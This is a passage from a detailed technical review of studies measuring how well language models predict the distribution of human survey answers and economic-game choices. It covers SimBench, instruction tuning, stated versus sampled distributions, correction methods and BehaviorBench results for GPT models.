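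Within most model families, each doubling of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) raised the score by roughly the same amount. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of about 5 points per doubling in both steps.

Other families fit this pattern less well. Qwen2.5-Instruct gained 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters but only 7 more by 72 billion, and Gemma 3 gained nothing between 12 and 27 billion. The score of the base version of Llama 3.1, which has had no instruction tuning, fell from 4.12 to 1.21 between 8 and 70 billion. Hu and colleagues ran the larger base model at lower numerical precision, which may account for part of the drop.

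Across eight models, SimBench scores also correlated with scores on other tests, at 0.94 for MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and 0.48 for a test of competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving, but eight models are too few to establish this. The 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap, running from roughly 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics.

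### Which answers the models predict well

The overall score hides large differences between datasets. The table gives Hu and colleagues' population scores for some of them.

| What people answered | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude with reasoning | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot's reply unsafe? | 78.0 | 75.3 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Classic trolley dilemmas | 70.7 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 44.0 |
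| US opinion polls (OpinionQA) | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| African opinion polls | 47.8 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 43.7 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 30.1 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 27.0 | 28.4 | 61.9 | 28.9 |
| Latin American opinion polls | 19.6 | 18.9 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Choices between lotteries | 5.5 | 15.8 | −12.2 | 10.8 |
| Machiavellianism | −9.2 | −19.3 | −15.8 | −33.4 |
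| How funny is a joke? | −19.2 | −12.9 | −7.8 | −15.5 |
| Whom should a self-driving car save? | −38.2 | −56.7 | −47.7 | −28.2 |

In Hu and colleagues' view, models predict stated attitudes well but choices badly. The table only partly supports this. Models score low on the Latin American polls, which ask about attitudes, and high on the trolley dilemmas, which ask for a choice, though there are only 15 trolley cases.

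A low score can also mean that the denominator is small because an even split was already close to people's answers. In a regression that controls for the model and for how much people disagree, TVD was about 0.10 lower on the lotteries than on the African polls, even though the lottery scores are far worse. On the jokes, TVD was 0.11 higher than on the polls, so the models' predictions there really were poor.

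The paper also claims that models do badly on traits and beliefs that developers train them to avoid. The scores for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, fit this explanation. But the paper lists conspiracy beliefs among the datasets where models often do worse than an even split, and all five top models have positive scores there, from 16.0 to 32.6.

Describing a narrower group made predictions worse. Hu and colleagues compared each demographic score with the score for the whole population on the same question. The top five models lost 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points), followed by political groups (5.0), and smallest for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Losses of this kind would occur if models exaggerate how much a group determines opinion, as Chen and colleagues found in other surveys. Because the test questions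 divide the groups, the losses are probably smaller on typical questions.

### More reasoning hardly helps

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could use up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 at its low reasoning setting to 28.99 at its high one. Prompting models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3.

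Reasoning seems to help on some tasks and hurt on others, which the overall average doesn't show. With reasoning, Claude's score rose from 5.5 to 15.8 on the lotteries but fell on other tasks, including by 18.5 points on self-driving cars. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, whereas people often rely on rules of thumb. If so, it should hurt most on the lotteries, where one option often has the higher expected payoff, but Claude's score rose there.

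Newer models also gain little from reasoning when they predict the answers of individual survey respondents. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, although it raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83% to 93% of the human level. In *General Decision Models* (2026), two other models gained 2.5 to 3.2 points, but reasoning took 103 to 212 seconds per answer. Pew Research Center found similar accuracy at low, medium and high reasoning effort, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

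### Models released since

The newest models in SimBench date from early 2025. There appear to be no published scores for their successors, and other experiments give only indirect evidence about them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had 640 personas answer eight questions and compared the results with population surveys. GPT-6-sol's results differed from the human shares by 31 percentage points on average, and those of the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. But each persona gave a single answer, a method that tends to understate disagreement, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-6-sol would state a distribution.

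*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state distributions for 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average TVD of 0.142, against 0.271 for an even split, which would score about 48 by SimBench's formula. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 67 on SimBench's own selection of Pew questions, so the choice of questions affects scores too much for this comparison to show whether models have improved. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests behavioural tasks, ranks models by how many others they beat, so its results can't be compared with these scores.

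### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum, so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. Tuned models did better by up to 40 points where people agreed. The advantage shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a disadvantage above that. (The vaccine question, with 40, 35, 15 and 10%, has a normalized entropy of 0.90.)

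The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and individual questions vary much more. A regression on single predictions, with entropy, dataset and model as inputs, explained only 17% of the variance in TVD.

The explanation Hu and colleagues offer rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order in which they are compared:

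$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

In a hypothetical population, 49% choose the first of four options, 49% choose the last, and 1% choose each of the other two. Two models predict this distribution imperfectly.

| Model's shares | $D(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ | $D(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{people})$ | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.86 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 2.27 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

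Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, minimizes the first divergence. This divergence is mass-covering: it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something common, so it favours the flat distribution. Training on human preferences typically includes the reverse divergence, which penalizes probability placed where the target has little. The reverse divergence is mode-seeking, so it favours the model that captures one camp and ignores the other. The two models score equally badly on TVD.

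The direction of the divergence cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that matched the population exactly would have zero divergence in either direction. Preference training also changes the target distribution by multiplying the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If a base model assigns 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and the factor for the first is nine times the factor for the second, the new target is 93% and 7%.

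Results from intermediate versions of OLMo 2 fit this account poorly. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, a mass-covering objective, and then trained it on preferences. Preference training raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model from −20.5 to 9.4 and that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 11.3 to 19.8, but it lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter model.

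Like the base models, a method that always predicts an even split does relatively well when people disagree. Its TVD on a yes-or-no question falls from 0.5 when everyone agrees to 0 when people are equally divided, even though it uses no information about them. The best base model scored only 15.9, so a simpler explanation for some of the base models' apparent skill on divisive questions may be that their predictions are vague.

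To estimate the harm from narrower predictions, Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Instruction tuning lowered the normalized entropy of the predictions by 0.11, and each unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect, through entropy, of −1.74 points. The direct effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following, was +6.46 points, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

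### Tuning or the method of asking?

SimBench scores base models by their token probabilities and tuned models by the distributions they state, so every comparison between the two types changes both the training and the elicitation method. The mediation analysis cannot separate the two effects because a model's type determines which method was used. The +6.46 may therefore include a benefit from the method.

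In a supplementary test, Hu and colleagues also scored the tuned models by token probabilities. Every model did worse than with stated distributions, often scoring far below 0. This is a good reason to ask tuned models for stated distributions, but it also means that the average gain of 4.72 points depends on changing the method. The test doesn't include stated distributions from base models, so it can't measure how tuning affects the ability to state them.

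Grief-Albert and colleagues made that comparison for three pairs of models. They asked each model to state a distribution. Separately, they had it answer many times in free text as an interview participant, and another model sorted the replies into the options. The table gives the average TVD on the Pew questions.

| Model | Stated, base | Stated, tuned | Sampled, base | Sampled, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
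| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Tuning made the sampled answers much worse but improved the stated distributions in two of the three pairs. A comparison like SimBench's would set sampled answers from base models against stated distributions from tuned ones. Average TVD falls from 0.262 to 0.228 between those two columns. About half of that improvement remains when both models state a distribution, and the other half comes from the change of method.

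So instruction tuning probably improves stated distributions a little, at least in larger models. The crossover at an entropy of 0.8 is less certain, because neither experiment compares base and tuned models by the same method at different levels of disagreement. Also, the mode-seeking explanation is about how likely a model is to give each answer, and a model that would always choose "a lot" on the vaccine question can still write that 40% of people would choose it.

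In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the same method for every model, measuring the probability it gave to people's actual responses in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, has nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models almost always did better than their tuned versions. The differences were small, but they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the tuned models' worse results, because they were also less accurate at picking the most likely human response.

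### Centaur: training on human choices

Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the instruction-tuned one. Minitaur, a smaller version, scored higher than Centaur, at 14.50, compared with 4.12 for its 8-billion-parameter base model.

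Hu and colleagues scored both Centaur and the base model by token probabilities, so Centaur's 7-point gain over the base model comes from its training. The gain is consistent with Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur also improved on experiments outside its training data. Centaur scored lower than the instruction-tuned Llama, but this gap is harder to interpret because that model was scored by a different method. Centaur did best where people disagreed, while the instruction-tuned model did best where they agreed, and Hu and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of training.

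### Could the models have seen the answers?

Many of the surveys were public before developers trained these models. Hu and colleagues give four reasons to think that memorization has little effect on the scores. Most of the data are archived in file formats that web scrapers can't easily read. A model that had seen individual responses would still have to tally them for a group such as women in Slovakia. Scores on OpinionQA, the dataset most likely to be in the training data, are far below 100. Scores also rise steadily with model size across datasets.

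The argument about adding up responses is strongest for narrow groups. For whole populations, polling organizations publish the percentages, so a model could learn them without seeing the raw data. Imperfect scores don't rule out memorization either, since a model may remember only some results, and only roughly. OpinionQA has one of the highest scores, up to 67.2 rather than the 60 the paper mentions in this argument. The rise in scores with model size is equally ambiguous because larger models also memorize more.

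The differences between surveys don't show whether memory helped. Scores are much lower on Latin American polls from 2023 than on the older US ones, as expected if it did, but they are between 44 and 49 on African polls from the same year. Models may simply know more about some populations than others. Surveys conducted after a model's training data ends would test this better, but SimBench's large national surveys all date from 2023 or earlier.

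## Opinion polls: the distribution a model states and the answer it gives

Instruction-tuned models did better on SimBench with stated distributions than with token probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already found the same on opinion questions, comparing token probabilities, strings of 30 sampled answers and stated distributions.

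One hundred of their questions came from Pew polls on contentious subjects, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans. Another hundred came from international surveys and covered subjects on which countries disagreed. To go beyond politics and values, the researchers also asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The prompts for the main comparison named a group, and half also included that group's real answers to similar questions (usually five).

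The table gives the average TVD from the human answers. An even split scored 0.363.

| Model | Stated | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

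These models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations ago. All three sets of raw token probabilities were less accurate than an even split across the options, largely because they put nearly all the probability on one or two of them. Flattening the probabilities afterwards by adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error but hardly reduced Llama's. Since this adjustment can't change the order of the options, Llama's token probabilities probably also favoured the wrong ones.

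The strings did better, although with only 30 answers even a string drawn from the true shares would have an average TVD of 0.115. If this sampling noise is independent of a model's other errors, and the two combine roughly as standard deviations do, it would raise GPT-4's TVD from 0.229 to about 0.256, which is about half of the actual increase. Noise explains much less of the increase for Opus, which stated the best distributions of the five models but wrote the second-worst strings. Models show the same weakness when they simulate coins with known odds.

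The advantage of stated distributions depends on how the model was trained. *BehaviorBench* also found that stated distributions usually beat repeated sampling, but Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in experiments, came second with sampled answers and last with stated distributions. It was trained to answer like a participant, which is a different task from estimating how many participants give each answer.

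Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the distributions. On the Pew and book questions, GPT-4's estimates were more accurate than the workers', with a TVD of 0.204 compared with 0.250. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are poor at guessing their political opponents' views and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

Naming a group in the prompt encouraged stereotypes. Models predicted that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 33%. Including real answers to similar questions in the prompt reduced this error and improved the overall results of every model except GPT-3.5.

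Newer models seem to state these distributions better. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, using the EMD-based alignment score, on which 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt named China, GPT-3.5 scored 0.785, GPT-4 0.825 and GPT-5 0.895. For Germany, the scores were 0.819, 0.874 and 0.913. Writing the prompt in Chinese and including real answers to five other questions also raised the average score for China across all eight models, from 0.836 to 0.877.

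### Two distributions, two top answers

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues compared the top option in a model's stated distribution with the top option in its token probabilities. They tested Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B on the World Values Survey. When the models had to answer for a particular country, the two top options differed on 37% of the questions.

The normalized entropy of the human answers averaged 0.766. The stated distributions were somewhat flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much sharper, at 0.17 to 0.51.

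A sharp distribution is reasonable when the prompt asks for one answer, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. This explains the difference in entropy but not the difference in top options, since the top option in both distributions should be the group's most popular answer. On the 37% of questions where the top options differ, at least one must be wrong. Some disagreement is expected, because a small error can reverse the ranking of two options in a flat distribution. The order in which the options are listed may also matter. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, many models' answers moved towards an even split when researchers shuffled the options.

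Neither the token probabilities nor the stated distributions are clearly better at finding the most popular answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring options, the token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the stated distributions 0.77 to 0.81. The stated distributions match the overall shape of people's answers better, but a user who only wants to know the majority view doesn't need that.

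### Why Mongolia came second

Liu and colleagues also compared OLMo's stated distributions with the answers from all 66 countries and regions in the survey, without naming a country in the prompt. The distributions matched answers from the United States most closely, with Mongolia just behind, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

Mongolians' answers and OLMo's stated distributions are both spread almost evenly over the options. The last row of the table, calculated from the two scores above it, shows how much lower OLMo's error is than an even split's, as a proportion of the even split's error.

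| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's alignment score | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Even split's alignment score | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Error removed | 46% | 18% | 7% |

By this measure, OLMo is far closer to American than to Mongolian opinion. In their earlier study, the same three researchers noticed high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia and suggested that a model might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. Flatness is a simpler explanation for Mongolia's high score.

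A raw alignment score therefore can't show which country a model represents best. An even split scores as high for Mongolia as GPT-5 did on average in the earlier study (0.862). Comparisons between models on the same country, such as those for China and Germany above, are safer because the even split's score is the same for every model.

### Mixing the two

Liu and colleagues want a single distribution that keeps the stated shape but has the same top option as the token probabilities. They take a weighted average:

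$$q = w\,q^{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,q^{\text{stated}}$$

If $t$ is the option with the highest token probability, they choose the weight $w$ that minimizes

$$\text{TVD}(q,\,q^{\text{stated}}) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \max_{k \neq t} q_k - q_t\right)$$

The first term keeps the mixture close to the stated distribution. The second penalizes the mixture whenever another option has more probability than the model's own top answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Fitting $w$ requires no human answers, but the researchers did use them to choose $\lambda$. For each model, they picked the value for which the rate of agreement with the model's own answer minus the TVD from people was largest.

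They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three datasets from Meister and colleagues' benchmark, using separate questions for fitting and scoring. The stated distribution alone had the same top option as the token probabilities on 71.6% of questions. The mixture raised this to 95.6%, but it also raised the total variation distance from human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%.

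This increase, which Liu and colleagues call slight, looks larger when compared with the 36.3% that an even split scored in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. If that figure holds here, the stated distributions beat an even split by 7.5 points, but the mixture beats it by only 2.5.

The mixture's average entropy, 0.73, is close to the human 0.75, but the mixture can still put too much probability on the wrong options. Suppose a model states the true shares for the vaccine question, 40, 35, 15 and 10%, while its token probabilities are 5, 90, 4 and 1%. With a weight of 0.4 on the token probabilities, about the median of the fitted weights, the mixture is 26, 57, 11 and 6%. Its largest share is now on "somewhat", the model's own answer, and its TVD is 0.22, compared with 0 for the stated distribution.

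The researchers' overall measure, agreement minus TVD, gives the mixture an average of 0.618. An even split with a tiny amount of probability added to the model's own top answer could score higher. Its agreement would be 100% and its TVD still about 36.3%, which gives 0.637, even though it contains almost nothing about how opinion is divided.

Whether a prediction should match the model's own answer depends on how the prediction will be used. Someone studying which opinions a chatbot expresses needs to know what it will answer. So does someone running a simulation in which each artificial citizen gives the model's single answer, because the stated distribution never appears in that simulation, however well it scores. Liu and colleagues are right that such users should check the agreement rate.

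Agreement between a model's stated distribution and its answer has no value in itself for estimating what a population thinks. A pollster who plans to vote for one candidate can still forecast a win for the other. But the prompt told the model to answer for the group, so its top answer is a second estimate of the majority view and could in principle improve the stated distribution. At the weights Liu and colleagues chose, it made the estimate worse.

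Meister and colleagues suggest running simulations without mixing, by asking the model for its stated distribution and drawing answers with an ordinary random-number generator. This gives each question the stated shares, but it loses the links between questions if the program draws each answer separately. As *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* points out, answers to different questions would then be uncorrelated among people with the same profile. Real people who distrust vaccines may also tend to distrust doctors, but simulated people would not show this link unless their profiles already captured it.

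### Corrections learned from survey data

Some errors recur from question to question, so a researcher with real answers to a few questions can try to learn a correction for the rest. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* does this with a regression applied to each answer option separately. If a model assigns 60% to "a lot" and 25% of human respondents chose it, that pair of numbers becomes a training example. The trained regression then adjusts each share in a new distribution, and a final step rescales the shares to sum to 1.

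Across 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys, this raised alignment on unseen questions by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from methods that had started with poor alignment. When the prompt named no group, average alignment for the strongest model in each of five families rose from 64 to 85 if the distribution came from five sampled answers, and from 80 to 85 if the model stated the distribution. One to ten full distributions were usually enough training data.

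The regression may have needed so little data because it learned something very simple. On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen corrected scores for those five models are exactly 80.3, across different models and methods. A regression that ignored its input and predicted the same share for every option would produce this pattern, because rescaling equal shares gives an even split. The scores vary more on the other two surveys, so this can't be the full explanation. But the correction also helped most where models had been furthest off. For stated distributions, average alignment rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

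In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on 70% of about 1,500 Pew questions to make its token probabilities match the human shares. The average EMD fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Flattening all of the original model's distributions with a single temperature, without retraining, lowered its EMD to 0.17. More than half of the improvement from fine-tuning could therefore come from flatter distributions rather than from learning about opinion.

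The rest carried over to new subjects. In a separate test, training on one topic improved alignment on nearly every other topic, with some of the largest gains between related topics such as politics and trust in institutions. The training also made the model less accurate on most of the subjects Jo sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, left about a third of its short stories unfinished.

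Fine-tuning can also correct how varied a model's answers are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. For the vaccine question, this chance is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.315. In three of the four small models they tested, it was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and training on enough survey answers brought all four models close to the human level. They also prove that the gap between a model and people on this measure can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's (with natural logarithms), so a model that learns the right share for each answer also learns the right amount of variety.

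Fine-tuning is less obviously useful when a researcher already has a sample of answers to the question of interest, because a model that merely reproduces the sample adds nothing to it. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, try to improve on the sample by using what models have learned about differences between groups. A model may estimate poorly how many people like sports cars but still correctly predict that young people like them more than middle-aged people do.

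Their training has two stages. The first fits the model's token probabilities to each group's answers in the sample. The second takes pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as whether they live in a city or the countryside, and estimates how that difference usually shifts the answers. It then adjusts the model's prediction for the smaller group to match this shift. Small groups benefit most because their samples are the noisiest.

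Huang and colleagues used samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people from five large surveys. The average EMD from the full survey was 0.135 for the sample itself, 0.121 for Qwen3-4B with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 with the second stage added. They estimate that their method needs 53 to 69% less survey data for similar accuracy. The benefit nearly disappears with very large samples.

The method also works on questions for which the model has seen no answers, but it then needs many other survey results. Huang and colleagues trained on about 6,800 combinations of country and question from the World Values Survey. For new questions in the same countries, the EMD of Qwen3-32B was 0.088 without training, 0.062 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.051 with both stages. For African countries left out of the training data, the figures were 0.105, 0.067 and 0.062. The second stage helped less there, probably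 because group differences learned in one population don't fully apply in another. The untrained models had to answer with option labels, so these results don't show how much fine-tuning would improve on a good stated distribution.

If a researcher can ask even 100 people the question itself, there is a simpler use for their answers. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, have a model predict the answers of a large group and of the 100 people, then use its error on the 100 to correct the total. With $y$ for real answers and $\hat{y}$ for predictions, the estimate is

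$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean}(\hat{y}_{\text{large group}}) + \text{mean}(y - \lambda\hat{y})_{\text{100 people}}$$

$\lambda$, here a number from 0 to 1, determines how much the predictions count. Suppose the model predicts an average of 3.0 for the large group and 2.9 for the 100 people, who actually average 2.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 3.0 − (2.9 − 2.6) = 2.7. The formula also works for the share of people choosing an option, if each answer is coded as 1 for that option and 0 otherwise.

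Krsteski and colleagues tried this on a diet survey and two Pew questions. The uncorrected averages were off by 35 to 86%, depending on how they produced the simulated answers. With the correction and the best $\lambda$, the error fell to between 3 and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the 100 people's answers. Adding the model's predictions improved precision by only 1 to 7% on average, as much as surveying one to seven more people would have. Still, with a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for this correction worked better than using them all for fine-tuning.

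This correction doesn't transfer, because every new question needs new human answers, but past surveys can help researchers decide how many. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and model answers to predict which questions the model's errors will vary most on, so that a researcher can assign more of the human sample to those questions without running a pilot survey first.

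## Economic games: do successive GPT models predict behaviour better?

Polls record what people say they think, while economic games record what people choose when the outcome depends on other players or on luck. *BehaviorBench*, which appeared in June 2026 and has since added newer models, includes nine such choices from seven games. It tests four GPT models on all nine: GPT-4.1 (April 2025), GPT-5.4 (March 2026), and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol (both July 2026).

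In the Bomb Risk game, one of 100 boxes contains a bomb. The player decides how many boxes to open and earns a point for each, or nothing if one of them contains the bomb. Opening $n$ boxes earns $n(100-n)/100$ points on average, which is highest at 50 boxes. In the Public Goods game, four players have $20 each and decide how much to put into a shared project. Every player then receives half of the total, so a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gave it but $2 to the group. A selfish player contributes nothing, although all four would finish with $40 instead of $20 if everyone contributed everything. In the Trust game, an investor sends part of $100 to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to send back.

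The human choices come from MobLab, a platform where people played these games between 2015 and 2023. After removing invalid moves and games with non-standard rules, the researchers had 379,754 choices by 76,035 people. They drew a few hundred for each game and task and rescaled them to 0–100, so a $5 contribution out of $20 becomes 25.

### Three tasks and two measures

In the first task, the prompt tells the model that it is a player in an economics game, explains the rules and asks for one opening move. It doesn't mention predicting what people do, so the distribution comes from repeatedly sampling the model's own move. In the second task, the model sees the earlier rounds of a real player, described as its own, and chooses the next move. The third task gives the model a person's opening moves in other games and asks for that person's opening move in a new one.

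*BehaviorBench* scores the distributions by EMD, because it reflects both the average and the shape, and individual predictions by mean absolute error, because a near miss should count for less than a wide one. If $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$ and $y_i$ is that person's choice, then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}|$$

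where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in each list. Suppose one player contributes nothing and another contributes everything. A model that mixes the two up has an EMD of 0 and an error of 100. A model that predicts half for both gets 50 on each measure.

The EMD is never larger than the mean absolute error, and the two are equal whenever a model predicts the same answer for everyone. A model with no information about the individuals gets its lowest mean absolute error by predicting the median for all of them, which produces a very poor distribution.

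### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

The table shows averages over all games. The last column is the EMD expected from sampling noise alone, which the researchers estimated by resampling the human answers.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, EMD | 27.5 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 2.0 |
| Next round, EMD | 6.9 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 16.1 | 1.5 |
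| Next round, error | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 22.0 | – |
| From other games, EMD | 16.3 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| From other games, error | 27.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 25.5 | – |

The newer models give better distributions when they see a person's choices in other games, but worse ones when they see earlier rounds of the same game. The table compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 on individual games to show which games account for these changes. Each cell gives the EMD for GPT-4.1, followed by the EMD for GPT-5.4.

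| Choice | Opening move | Next round | From other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share $100 with a passive player | 25.8 / 25.8 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 15.4 / 5.9 |
| Ultimatum: offer a split | 16.5 / 12.3 | – | 9.4 / 8.4 |
| Ultimatum: lowest acceptable offer | 32.4 / 32.4 | – | 11.0 / 5.2 |
| Trust: investor | 47.1 / 37.9 | 2.3 / 17.3 | 16.6 / 10.4 |
| Trust: banker who received $50 | 19.6 / 37.1 | 15.1 / 9.7 | 16.0 / 6.0 |
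| Trust: banker who received $100 | – | 8.4 / 2.5 | – |
| Public Goods | 21.3 / 41.8 | 8.4 / 34.7 | 18.4 / 14.9 |
| Bomb Risk | 15.4 / 17.7 | 5.0 / 17.2 | 10.3 / 17.4 |
| Beauty Contest | 25.1 / 35.5 | 8.1 / 9.4 | 18.3 / 21.1 |
| Push/Pull | 44.5 / 42.0 | 5.6 / 28.6 | 30.9 / 37.2 |

In the next-round task, the rise in individual error is due to two choices. Error rose from 21.0 with GPT-4.1 to 33.0 with GPT-5.4 for the Trust investor, and from 18.3 to 36.4 for Public Goods. Over the other six choices, GPT-5.4's average error was a point lower. On Public Goods, its EMD of 34.7 is almost as large as its error, so nearly all of the error comes from predictions that were too high or too low as a group, or that varied too little. Predicting that everyone contributes nothing would produce this pattern, but neither measure shows whether the predictions were too high or too low.

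The missing sign also matters in Push/Pull, a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn $400 each if both play "Push" and $300 each if both play "Pull", but a player who pulls while the other pushes takes $700 and leaves the other with nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an EMD of 57.0 on the opening move, which is the score for always playing one card when 57% of people play the other. GPT-4.1 could only have scored 44.5 by playing the same card as Claude about 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 could have scored 42.0 by playing that card 85% of the time or the other card 99% of the time, so the two GPT models could have nearly equal scores even if they usually played different cards.

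Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose measuring a model's accuracy by the number of human observations a conventional algorithm would need to predict as well. With household survey data, they estimated about 20 observations for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. For the opening move in Push/Pull, two observations are enough to beat GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. A forecast based only on the choices of two random players has an expected EMD of about 28, well below either model's score.

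### The same answer for everyone

In Bomb Risk, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all had an EMD of 17.7 on the opening move. Models from four companies are very unlikely to match to the decimal unless they all gave the same answer nearly every time. That answer is almost certainly 50, the number of boxes with the highest expected payoff. If so, each model's distribution is a single spike at 50, while the choices of the people in the sample differed from 50 by an average of 17.7 boxes.

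Information about the player made little difference. When GPT-5.4 saw a person's choices in other games, its EMD in Bomb Risk was 17.4 and its individual error was 17.9, so it was still giving nearly everyone the same number. GPT-4.1 varied its predictions and had a much better EMD, 10.3, but a much worse error, 26.2, because it often assigned those predictions to the wrong people. Terra's error of 17.7 and Sol's of 17.9 suggest that they also gave nearly everyone the same number. GPT-5.4's lower average error in this task comes entirely from Bomb Risk. Without that game, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both average about 27.

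The spike may not be at the choice that maximizes the player's payoff. All four GPT models scored 25.8 on the opening move of the Dictator game, where a selfish player gives nothing and a fair one gives $50. If people give $25 on average and nobody gives more than $50, a model that always gives $0 and one that always gives $50 have the same EMD from the human distribution.

When a prompt asks for the model's own move, it is reasonable for the model to give the same answer every time. This doesn't show that it would predict the same choice from everyone else. On the moral scenarios, GPT-5's stated proportions were far better than its repeated answers, so the newer models may be able to predict the spread of people's choices better than their own moves suggest.

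### Is reasoning the cause?

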